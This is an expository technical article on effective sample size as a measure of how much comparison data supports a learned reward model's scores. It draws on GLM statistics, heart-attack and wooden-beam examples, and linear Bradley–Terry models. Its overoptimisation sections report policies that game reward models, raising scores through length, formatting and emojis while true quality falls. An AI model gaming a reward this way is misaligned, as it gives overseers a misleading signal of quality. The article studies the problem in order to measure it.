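# Effective sample size as a measure of data support for learned reward models

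## Reward models and the problem of thin data

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

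The comparisons cover only a small fraction of what a language model can write. The reward model still scores any text, and the score doesn't show whether ten thousand comparisons or none were relevant to it. A statistical measure called effective sample size could provide this information. It expresses a prediction's uncertainty as a number of similar cases, so a very uncertain prediction might rest on the equivalent of three cases and a more certain one on four hundred.

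### From comparisons to a score

The standard way to build a reward model, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts with a collection of prompts. A language model writes two or more responses to each prompt, and an annotator marks the preferred response in a pair. Each label is one comparison. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods carried over to ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for this step in 2022. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used around a million preference pairs.

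Annotators supply choices, but the training of a language model needs scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% probability of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% probability, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a single reward has no meaning by itself, and comparisons provide evidence only about the difference in reward between two responses.

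The network is usually a language model with a new last layer. The prompt and response go in as text, and the last hidden layer turns them into a long vector of numbers, the embedding $\phi(x,y)$. The new layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers, $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$, and that sum is the score. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

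$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the network gives the chosen response a much higher reward than the rejected one, and large when it ranks them in the wrong order. Most developers make a single pass through the comparisons, because the network tends to overfit with more.

### Putting the score to work

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. This does not change the language model.

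Reinforcement learning changes the model. The policy (the language model in training) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process would chase the score anywhere, so developers nearly always add a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

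The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ give every response the same probability. It is large when the policy often writes text that the starting model would almost never write. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The conventional formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 6 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000.

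The penalty measures the policy's distance from the starting model, not from the comparison data. A policy can stay close to the starting model on a kind of prompt that no annotator ever judged, and the penalty will be small despite the missing data.

### The gold reward model experiment

By 2022 practitioners knew that optimising too hard against a reward model made answers worse. Few had measured the effect, because tracking true quality throughout training takes an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model and treated its score as the true quality of a response. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models,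 from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a policy against each small model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and tracked its score on both the small model and the gold model.

The trained model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, levelled off, and then fell. This is reward overoptimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fitted the gold score well:

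$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty weight above) determines the later loss, so under best-of-N the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a small one, which suggests that the reward model sets the limit.

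The KL penalty raised the learned reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same amount of optimization, so no single KL value marks where overoptimization becomes a danger for both methods.

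More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the pattern was messier than for model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not raise the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially, so the improvement came from the additional distinct labels rather than the extra training steps.

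*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is a modern rerun that gives stronger evidence on the role of data. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew very slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and plain $\log M$ fit the data about equally well (explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation), but the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$, which explains only 57%.

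Their theory is more useful for present purposes than the exact curve. It bounds the achievable gain over the starting policy by

$$\sigma_R \sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all responses that a given prompt makes relevant. The product $pM$ is then, roughly, the number of comparisons that bear on one prompt. The proof turns on a simple fact: if a response appears in no comparison, the data leave its expected reward at the overall average, so nobody can gain by picking it. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL allowance should grow only with $\log(pM)$.

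This is already a coarse count of relevant data. It gives a single average for all prompts, and the theory treats each response's reward as independent of the others. A neural reward model, however, generalizes from one response to similar ones. How much it can generalize differs between responses, and neither experiment measured this.

### Learned rewards beside checked ones

Training no longer relies only on learned scores. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can. It reserves learned reward models for work such as open-ended helpfulness, where no program can decide what is correct. Some recipes use both. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, combined checked rewards on reasoning problems with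 reward models for general preferences.

Even in open-ended work, learned reward models now compete with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies as a judge. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubrics as increasingly the default there. Policies can overfit these judges too, as Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. But a judge that works from a written rubric may have no set of comparisons from which to calculate an effective sample size. The measure applies to reward models trained on comparisons, which are a narrower class than they were in 2022.

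### Why a score can be wrong

A reward model's score may be wrong because few comparisons bear on it. Suppose the annotators compared answers to everyday questions, and the policy now writes legal contracts. The reward model will still score the contracts, but the scores could easily have been different if the annotators had seen another batch of questions. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich benchmark of uncertainty methods, calls this epistemic uncertainty, the usual term. More comparisons relevant to the score would reduce it.

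Labels are also noisy, because annotators make mistakes and disagree with one another. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of this noise by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always using the gold model's preferred response. A third of the 300,000 labels flipped. The slow growth with data remained because independent mistakes average out as labels accumulate, though the fit was somewhat looser. Noise therefore affects how much information a single label carries, and a count in units of labels takes that into account. Noise is different from a shortage of data, though. If a thousand annotators split evenly between two responses, there is plenty of evidence that the responses are about equally good.

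A reward model can also learn the wrong thing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies use length, markdown formatting and emojis to raise their scores without giving better answers. If annotators reliably prefer longer answers for some incidental reason, more comparisons from the same annotators will only make the reward model more confident in scoring longer answers higher. The Bradley–Terry formula can itself cause errors that persist even with unlimited data, because it puts responses on a single scale and some sets of preferences don't fit one, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For such cases, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting reward depends on which responses were compared.

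Of these problems, a count of similar cases directly measures only the shortage of relevant comparisons. Work by Gao and colleagues suggests that this shortage is large enough to matter. They show that if a reward model's error is random noise with the same normal distribution for every response, average gold reward always rises with the score, but by less than the score does. In their experiment the gold reward fell, so they attribute most of the drop to responses unlike the training data.

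But thin data breaks the assumption of equal noise, and a made-up example shows how that alone can make high scores misleading. Suppose true quality and the reward model's errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero, and true quality has a variance of 1. For 99% of responses the reward model has ample data, and its error has a variance of 0.1. For the other 1% it has almost no data, and its error has a variance of 9. Responses that score 2 then have an average true quality of 1.8. The average rises to 2.5 at a score of 3, then falls to 1.4 at a score of 4 and about 0.5 at a score of 5. Responses that score 5 come almost entirely from the badly supported 1%, because only those errors are often large enough to produce such a score. A policy optimized for high scores therefore ends up favouring the reward model's largest mistakes, even though the reward model has no systematic bias.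 A developer who knew which responses belonged to the 1% could discount their scores and avoid this drop in true quality.

### The proposal and its status

The proposal is to report each score with the number of similar cases supporting it, and to trust the score less when that number is small. A response that scores 4 with three supporting cases might then rank below one that scores 3 with four hundred.

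Much of the appeal of effective sample size is that it is expressed as a number of similar comparisons. Existing methods can already report that a reward is uncertain by 0.6 in either direction, but few people can tell whether that is a lot. Almost anyone can judge whether a handful of comparisons is enough to rely on for a training run. However, it is hard to define which comparisons are similar. In a neural reward model, similarity depends on the embedding, which is itself learned, and two texts with similar embeddings may differ in exactly the respect a person cares about.

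Statisticians have worked out how to calculate effective sample size for simpler models. *RewardUQ* surveys ways to estimate the uncertainty of a reward, including training several reward models and measuring their disagreement, and approximating the spread of plausible weights around those of a single model. It also lists many studies that penalise or filter out uncertain responses during training. None of the methods it surveys gives a number of similar cases. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published work that estimates effective sample size, under that name, for individual scores from a neural reward model. Nobody has shown that scores with a low effective sample size are the ones most often wrong, or that using this measure in training produces a better policy.

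## Effective sample size of a prediction in generalised linear models

Statisticians have worked out effective sample size in full for a family called generalised linear models. The family includes linear regression, which predicts a quantity, and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event. Each case enters the model as a list of numbers $x$, the predictors. For a hospital patient these might be age, blood pressure, and a 1 or 0 for diabetes. The model multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results, and turns the sum into an expected outcome:

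$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = g^{-1}(x^\top \beta)$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $\beta$ is the list of coefficients and $g$ is the link function. In linear regression $g$ is the identity function, so the expected outcome equals the sum $x^\top\beta$. In logistic regression $g^{-1}$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model, and $x^\top\beta$ is the log-odds of the event, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't.

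Fitting the model to $n$ training cases produces estimated coefficients $\hat\beta$. A fresh sample of $n$ cases would produce different coefficients and therefore different predictions. The variance of a prediction across such refits is its sampling variance. Within a single model, it can be tiny for a common kind of case and large for a rare one.

### Defining the count

In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) proposed the measure for medical predictions. Doctors sometimes present a patient's risk as a number out of "100 people like you". The 100 is only a common denominator and doesn't show how much data the estimate is based on. A confidence interval does convey this, but earlier studies suggested that such intervals have little effect on how patients perceive a risk and make them worry more. Thomassen and colleagues wanted a number close in spirit to "patients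 like you" that also expressed uncertainty.

Their definition uses an imaginary new patient, Sam. Suppose a doctor ignored the model, found $n_*$ independent patients with exactly Sam's predictor values, and averaged their outcomes. The variance of that average would be the variance of a single outcome divided by $n_*$. Sam's effective sample size is the $n_*$ that makes this average exactly as uncertain as the model's prediction $\hat y$:

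$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)}{n_*} = \mathrm{Var}(\hat y) \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n_* = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}$$

Suppose the model gives Sam a 20% risk of dying, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.2 has variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the prediction has variance 0.04² = 0.0016. The ratio is 100, so the prediction is as precise as a death rate estimated from 100 patients identical to Sam. With a standard error of 8 points, the effective sample size would be 25.

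It is still unclear whether people understand uncertainty better when it is expressed as an effective sample size. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to machine-learning models but leaves its usefulness for talking to patients to further research.

The term also has older meanings. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method whose successive draws resemble one another, effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same certainty. In importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to estimate averages under another, it measures how well the two distributions match. For a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing the data, it is the number of observations that would carry as much information as that belief. Unlike all of these, Thomassen's count applies to one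 prediction for one case.

### Linear regression and leverage

Linear regression assumes that each outcome is the sum $x^\top\beta$ plus normal noise, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every case. (This $\sigma^2$ has nothing to do with the logistic function.) Let $X$ be the table of training predictors, with one row per case. The least-squares coefficients and their covariance are

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta) = \sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$$

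The matrix $X^\top X$ adds up how much the training cases vary in each direction, and its inverse is large in directions that few cases cover. The prediction for a new case is $x^\top\hat\beta$, so its variance is $\sigma^2 x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$. The average of $n_*$ identical cases has variance $\sigma^2/n_*$. Setting the two equal cancels the noise:

$$n_* = \frac{1}{x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x}$$

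The denominator is the leverage, which statisticians have long used to find unusual data points. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, describe the leverage of a training case as the influence of its outcome on its fitted value. If the leverage is 1, the fitted model passes exactly through that case whatever its outcome, and the count is 1. If the leverage is 0.01, the case's outcome has little effect on its fitted value, because many other cases determine the prediction, and the count is 100.

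Hoaglin and Welsch show that the leverages of the $n$ training cases lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $k$, the number of coefficients, so the average leverage is $k/n$. Each count is the inverse of a leverage, so the harmonic mean of the counts is the inverse of the average leverage, $n/k$. With 1,000 training cases, the harmonic mean is 100 for a model with 10 coefficients and 50 for a model with 20. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any case with leverage above $2k/n$, which means a count below half the harmonic mean.

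With one predictor and an intercept, the leverage has a simple form, which Dalhousie University's *Leverage*, a set of lecture notes, gives as

$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}$$

A case at the average $\bar x$ has a count of $n$, the highest possible. The second term grows with the square of the distance from the average, so the count falls as a case moves away. The notes also show that if $r$ training cases have identical predictors, the leverage of each is at most $1/r$, so each has a count of at least $r$, as a count of similar cases should be.

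Hoaglin and Welsch predict the strength of ten wooden beams from their specific gravity and moisture content. With three coefficients, the harmonic mean of the counts is 3.3. Beam 6 is near the middle of the data and has a leverage of 0.148, so its count is 6.8. No other beam has the same specific gravity and moisture content, so almost all of that support comes from the assumption that strength changes linearly with both.

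Beam 4 has the lowest count, 1.7, because it is light and dry, while the lighter beams in the data tend to be moist. Neither measurement is extreme on its own. Leverage is high for unusual combinations like this one, which are hard to spot by checking one predictor at a time. A new beam with the lowest specific gravity in the data, 0.406, and the lowest moisture content, 8.8, would have a count of only 0.99, even though each value occurs in the training data. Moving further out, to a specific gravity of 0.35 and a moisture content of 8, lowers the count to about 0.4. Testing one such beam would give a more certain estimate than the model does. The count for a training case never falls below 1, because its own outcome is always part of the data.

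The linear formula does not use the training outcomes, so two datasets with the same predictors give the same effective sample sizes even if their outcomes differ in noise or pattern. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* that the precision of a linear prediction does not depend on the predicted value. In logistic regression, the effective sample size does depend on the training outcomes, and the precision of a prediction depends on the predicted value.

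### Logistic regression and the delta method

In logistic regression the outcome is 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a 1. The fitted model directly gives the variance of the predicted log-odds, $x^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta)x$, but the effective sample size is defined using the variance of the predicted probability $\hat p$.

The delta method converts one into the other. Over a short range the logistic curve is nearly straight, with slope $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. A small error in the log-odds therefore becomes an error in the probability that is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ times as large. At a probability of 50% the slope is 0.25, so an error of 0.2 in the log-odds moves the probability by 5 percentage points. At 98% the slope is about 0.02, and the same error moves it by only 0.4 points. Variances scale with the square of the slope:

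$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \big[\hat p(1-\hat p)\big]^2 \; x^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta)\, x$$

An average of $n_*$ identical cases has variance $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n_*$. Setting the two equal removes one factor of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ and leaves

$$n_* \approx \frac{1}{x^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta)\, x \;\cdot\; \hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

Sam's predicted risk is 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. At 20%, the slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the standard error in the log-odds is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. The formula gives an effective sample size of 1/(0.25² × 0.16), which is again 100.

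The covariance of the coefficients is usually estimated as $(X^\top V X)^{-1}$, where $V$ is a diagonal matrix that gives each training case the weight $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$. Statisticians call $X^\top V X$ the information matrix. A case with even odds gets the largest weight, 0.25, while one whose outcome was almost certain gets nearly none, because an expected outcome reveals little about the exact log-odds. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) expresses this matrix as the number of cases times the average information per case. Doubling the data with the same mix of cases therefore doubles the effective sample size of every prediction but leaves their relative support unchanged. If a rare kind of patient has a hundredth of the support of a common one, it will still have a hundredth in a dataset ten times as large.

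The same steps work for any generalised linear model. Let $\eta = x^\top\hat\beta$, and let $\mu'(\eta)$ be the slope of $g^{-1}$ at that point. The general formula is

$$n_* \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)}{\big[\mu'(\eta)\big]^2 \; x^\top (X^\top V X)^{-1} x}$$

where the weight of training case $i$ in $V$ is now $[\mu'(\eta_i)]^2/\mathrm{Var}(Y_i \mid x_i)$. The top is the variance of one outcome and the bottom is the approximate variance of the prediction, as in the definition. For training cases, $1/n_*$ is a weighted version of leverage. These weighted leverages also add up to $k$, so the harmonic mean of the counts is $n/k$ here too.

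### Heart-attack patients

Thomassen and colleagues tried the measure on GUSTO-I, a public dataset of 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7.0% of whom died within 30 days. They started with a subset of 1,214 patients. Only 28 of them were in shock when they reached hospital, and shock strongly predicts death.

In a linear model with age and shock as predictors, predictions for the 28 patients in shock had effective sample sizes between 25.2 and 28.0. The value cannot exceed 28 because only those patients provide evidence about the average outcome for people in shock. The model assumes that age has the same effect for everyone, so all 1,214 patients help to estimate that effect, and being unusually old or young lowers the effective sample size for a patient in shock only slightly. By the leverage formula, the lowest value, 25.2, belongs to someone roughly 24 years from the average age of the shock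 group. A patient in shock who heard only that the prediction came from a study of 1,214 people would get a very misleading idea of how much data supports it.

For the same patients, the logistic model gave effective sample sizes from 22.1 to 55.7. The range is wider because the formula now includes each patient's predicted risk. Some of the effective sample sizes exceed the number of patients in shock.

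Larger datasets raise the counts, but some patients can still have low ones. Thomassen and colleagues fitted two published models to the 23,034 GUSTO patients treated in the United States. One used 7 predictors and 13 coefficients, and the other used 15 predictors and 29 coefficients. The harmonic means of the counts are therefore about 1,770 and 790. Five patients had counts below 30 in the smaller model, and sixteen did in the larger one. An average would not have revealed these few patients.

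They then calculated effective sample sizes for the 17,796 patients treated outside the United States, whose data were not used to fit the models. Under the 7-predictor model, the values were similar to those of the American patients. Under the 15-predictor model, low values were more common among the foreign patients, which means that they more often had combinations of predictors that were rare in the American data. The calculation did not require the foreign patients' outcomes. A reward model developer could likewise compare the responses a policy generates with those the annotators judged, before anyone labels the new responses.

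A count of 30 is only a convenient marker. Thomassen and colleagues say that developers would need to choose a minimum effective sample size for a prediction to be useful, but they don't propose one. Ewout Steyerberg, who helped to develop the measure, listed "Effective N>10?" among topics for further research in a talk three years later.

In the 2025 paper, Thomassen and colleagues tested the logistic formula directly. They fitted a 15-predictor logistic model to the American patients, used it to generate 1,000 new sets of outcomes, and refitted the model to each set. They then measured how much each patient's prediction varied across the refitted models and calculated the patient's true effective sample size from that variation. On average, the formula's results matched the true values. But because the fitted model had generated the outcomes, the test shows only that the formula works when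 the model is correct.

### Similarity depends on the model

Patients count as "like Sam" when they have the same values for the predictors in the model. If the predictors are age and shock, two 70-year-olds in shock count as identical even if only one has diabetes. In the talk *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, Steyerberg (2026) connects this to the reference class problem in philosophy. Every person belongs to many groups with different death rates, and it is ambiguous which group's rate should be used as that person's risk.

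The effective sample size of a prediction can depend heavily on the choice of predictors. When Thomassen and colleagues added shock to a logistic model that had used only age, the effective sample sizes for patients in shock fell sharply. They had been in the hundreds because the age-only model grouped these patients with others of their age and left out the most important fact about them. A developer could raise low values by deleting predictors for rare conditions, but predictions for people with those conditions would get worse. Thomassen and colleagues consider it debatable whether effective sample sizes from different models can be compared at all.

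The wooden beams also show that a prediction can become more certain while its effective sample size falls. The Dalhousie notes add the square of moisture content to the model, so that strength can follow a curve. This reduces the typical error from 0.275 to 0.109. Beam 6's leverage rises from 0.148 to 0.616, so its effective sample size drops from 6.8 to 1.6, yet the standard error of its fitted strength also drops, from 0.106 to 0.085. This happens because effective sample size is measured relative to the noise in a single observation, and that noise is much lower under the better model.

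In the beam example, too, the count depends on assuming that the model is correct. The first model gives beam 6 a count of 6.8 whether strength changes in a straight line with moisture or rises and then falls. If the relationship is curved, the extra beams that seem to support the prediction are partly misleading, and the calculation doesn't reveal this. Sampling variance measures how much predictions would change with new data from the same source. A model with the wrong shape can make nearly the same wrong prediction every time, so its variance will be low and its counts high.

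Steyerberg's talk describes an experiment with data from 1,133 patients with ovarian tumours, in which 59,400 models predicted whether a tumour was malignant. The models differed in the amount of training data, in modelling choices, and in details of the data and patient population. More training data considerably reduced the uncertainty from limited samples, but the differences due to modelling choices and to data and population stayed large. Effective sample size reflects only the uncertainty from limited samples, so in a big dataset it can keep growing long after other problems have become the main source of error.

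### Why logistic counts can rise far from the data

In linear regression with an intercept, a prediction's effective sample size cannot exceed the number of training cases, but in logistic regression it can. In the subset of 1,214 patients, a logistic model with age and height as predictors gave some of the youngest patients higher effective sample sizes than patients of average age, and some values were above 1,214. In the 2025 study, the highest value was 63,125, from a training sample of 23,034. Values above the sample size occurred only for patients with extremely low predicted risks.

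The factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ in the formula causes this. As a case moves away from the training data, the variance of its log-odds grows roughly with the square of the distance, while the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1 and $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ shrinks exponentially. The count falls at first because the growing variance has the larger effect, then rises without limit once the exponential shrinkage outweighs it.

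A made-up example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a logistic regression has 1,000 training cases and one predictor, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The true intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. The last column of the table gives the count from a linear regression on a sample with the same spread of predictor values.

| Predictor value | Predicted probability | Standard error of the log-odds | Logistic count | Linear count |
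|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.07 | 830 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.18 | 290 | 200 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.34 | 490 | 59 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.50 | 1,590 | 27 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.67 | 6,650 | 15 |

A sample of 1,000 would rarely include a predictor value above 4. In that region, the linear model's effective sample size falls to 15, as one would expect from a measure of support, but the logistic model's rises to more than six times the size of the training set.

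The delta method inflates that last figure because it works poorly when the log-odds are this uncertain. If the error in the log-odds follows a normal distribution, the true variance of the probability at a value of 8 is about twice the approximation, and the count is nearer 3,400, still far above 1,000. The simulations with the GUSTO patients also produced true counts larger than the sample, so the approximation isn't the main cause of the high counts.

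Thomassen and colleagues accept that it is counterintuitive for extreme extrapolation to produce such large counts. They argue that a probability cannot go above 1, so if it always rises with the predictor, we should become more certain that it is close to 1 as the predictor becomes more extreme. The example supports this. At a predictor value of 8, a 95% confidence interval for the log-odds runs from about 6.7 to 9.3, which seems wide, but the corresponding probabilities run only from 99.88% to 99.99%, and few real samples could estimate a death rate that precisely.

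The defence is sound if the curve continues in the same direction, but there are no data at a value of 8 to check that. A very high count in this region therefore means that the prediction would hardly change if the model were refitted, even if there are no similar cases. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, warns that when the predicted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, leverage in logistic regression can become much smaller and is then a poor guide to how far a case lies from the data. In the example above, the count reaches its lowest point at a probability of almost exactly 0.9 and rises from there.

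The standard error of the log-odds increases all the way down the table, with no such turning point. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds is the difference between two rewards, so an effective sample size for a reward model can use this standard error directly.

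## Effective sample size in a linear reward model trained on comparisons

The simplest reward model to analyse has fixed features. The language model that produces the embedding $\phi(x,y)$ is frozen, and the comparisons determine only the last layer's weights $w$. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top d), \qquad d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$$

A linear reward model trained on comparisons is a logistic regression whose predictors are the differences between two embeddings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this result to work by Springall in 1973. The effective sample size of a logistic prediction therefore applies to this model too, but it counts comparisons instead of patients.

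### The information matrix for comparisons

Features matter more here than in most regressions. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of competing language models. Chatbot Arena can score each model without features because its 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models include each model more than 26,000 times on average. In reward model data, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. Without features, there would be no way to relate responses in different pairs, and a new response would have no support.

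The information matrix adds up what the comparisons contribute about each direction in feature space:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

Here $p_i$ is the fitted probability that the first response in comparison $i$ wins. With many comparisons, the covariance of the fitted weights is close to $H^{-1}$, so a predicted reward difference has variance

$$v = d^\top H^{-1} d$$

A comparison adds more to $H$ when its two embeddings are far apart. Comparisons are weighted as in any logistic regression, so about five comparisons with a predicted probability of 95% for one response have the same total weight as one 50:50 comparison.

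A made-up example with two features shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose the first feature measures how friendly a response is and the second how much legal detail it contains. Annotators judged 100 pairs that differed by one unit of friendliness, $d=(1,0)$, and only 4 pairs that differed by one unit of legal detail, $d=(0,1)$. They picked the friendlier response half the time and the more detailed one about three times in four, so the fitted weights are roughly $(0,1)$. (Exactly three wins out of four would give 1.1.) The friendliness comparisons contribute 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the matrix. The legal comparisons have a win probability of 73%, so they contribute 4 × 0.197 = 0.786:

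$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.786 \end{pmatrix}$$

The estimated reward for one unit of friendliness has a variance of 1/25 = 0.04, and for one unit of legal detail the variance is 1/0.786 = 1.27. The logistic count, $1/(v\,p(1-p))$, is then 100 for friendliness and 4.0 for legal detail, which equals the number of comparisons of each kind.

Developers can also use $H$ to decide which comparisons to collect next. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models. The best two were classical rules that use the last layer's information matrix and select comparisons that make the determinant of $H$ large. An older rule called G-optimality minimises the variance of chosen predictions, which comes closer to raising their effective sample sizes, but the developer must specify in advance which predictions matter.

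### Why a single response has no count

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the constant can differ between prompts, because any $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt cancels from the difference between two responses' rewards. More comparisons can therefore help determine that difference, but not the reward of either response alone.

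*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a small example with two responses, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The shared first feature cancels, so every comparison has the difference $(0,1)$ or its negative, and the data give no information about the first weight. The paper's matrix, which averages $dd^\top$ without the weights $p(1-p)$, therefore has a zero on its diagonal and no inverse. A common fix is to add a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the variance of the first response's reward is about 101 on this scale, and it grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. The variance of the difference between the two rewards is 0.99, and it stays below 1 for any positive $\lambda$.

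Many uncertainty methods nevertheless attach a separate uncertainty to each response. *RewardUQ* puts an upper and a lower bound on each reward, then bounds the difference between two rewards by subtracting the lower bound of one from the upper bound of the other. In the example above, each response has a standard error of about 10, so this procedure would give the difference an uncertainty of about 20, when the correct value is 1. Adding two uncertainties that come from the same matrix never understates the uncertainty of the difference, but can greatly overstate it because the sum ignores the errors that the two responses share. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* partly avoid this problem with a training term that pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero, which fixes the arbitrary constant by convention.

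Real embeddings may contain no feature that depends purely on the prompt. A program will then happily calculate $\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$ for a single response and return a finite number. That number is the variance of the gap between the response and an imaginary one whose embedding is all zeros, which probably corresponds to no text. (AdvPO, a method for training policies cautiously, sums over individual responses instead of differences when it builds its matrix.)

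Annotators could instead compare responses to different prompts. Shen and colleagues found that including such comparisons made labelling considerably more efficient, and the Bradley–Terry regression handles them in the same way. These comparisons would make rewards comparable across prompts, but one arbitrary constant for the whole model would remain.

### Choosing a reference response

A count therefore belongs to a pair of responses. To give one response a count, a developer has to measure it against a reference response, and the choice can change the answer enormously. Take a response with one unit of friendliness and three of legal detail, using the matrix from the legal example:

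| Reference response | Difference $d$ | Logistic count |
|---|---|---|
| No friendliness, no legal detail | (1, 3) | 1.9 |
| Equally friendly, one unit less legal detail | (1, 2) subtracted, leaving (0, 1) | 4.0 |
| Equally detailed, but not friendly | (0, 3) subtracted, leaving (1, 0) | 100 |

All three figures are correct. The data contain plenty of evidence about how friendliness affects a legal answer but very little about whether the answer should contain legal detail.

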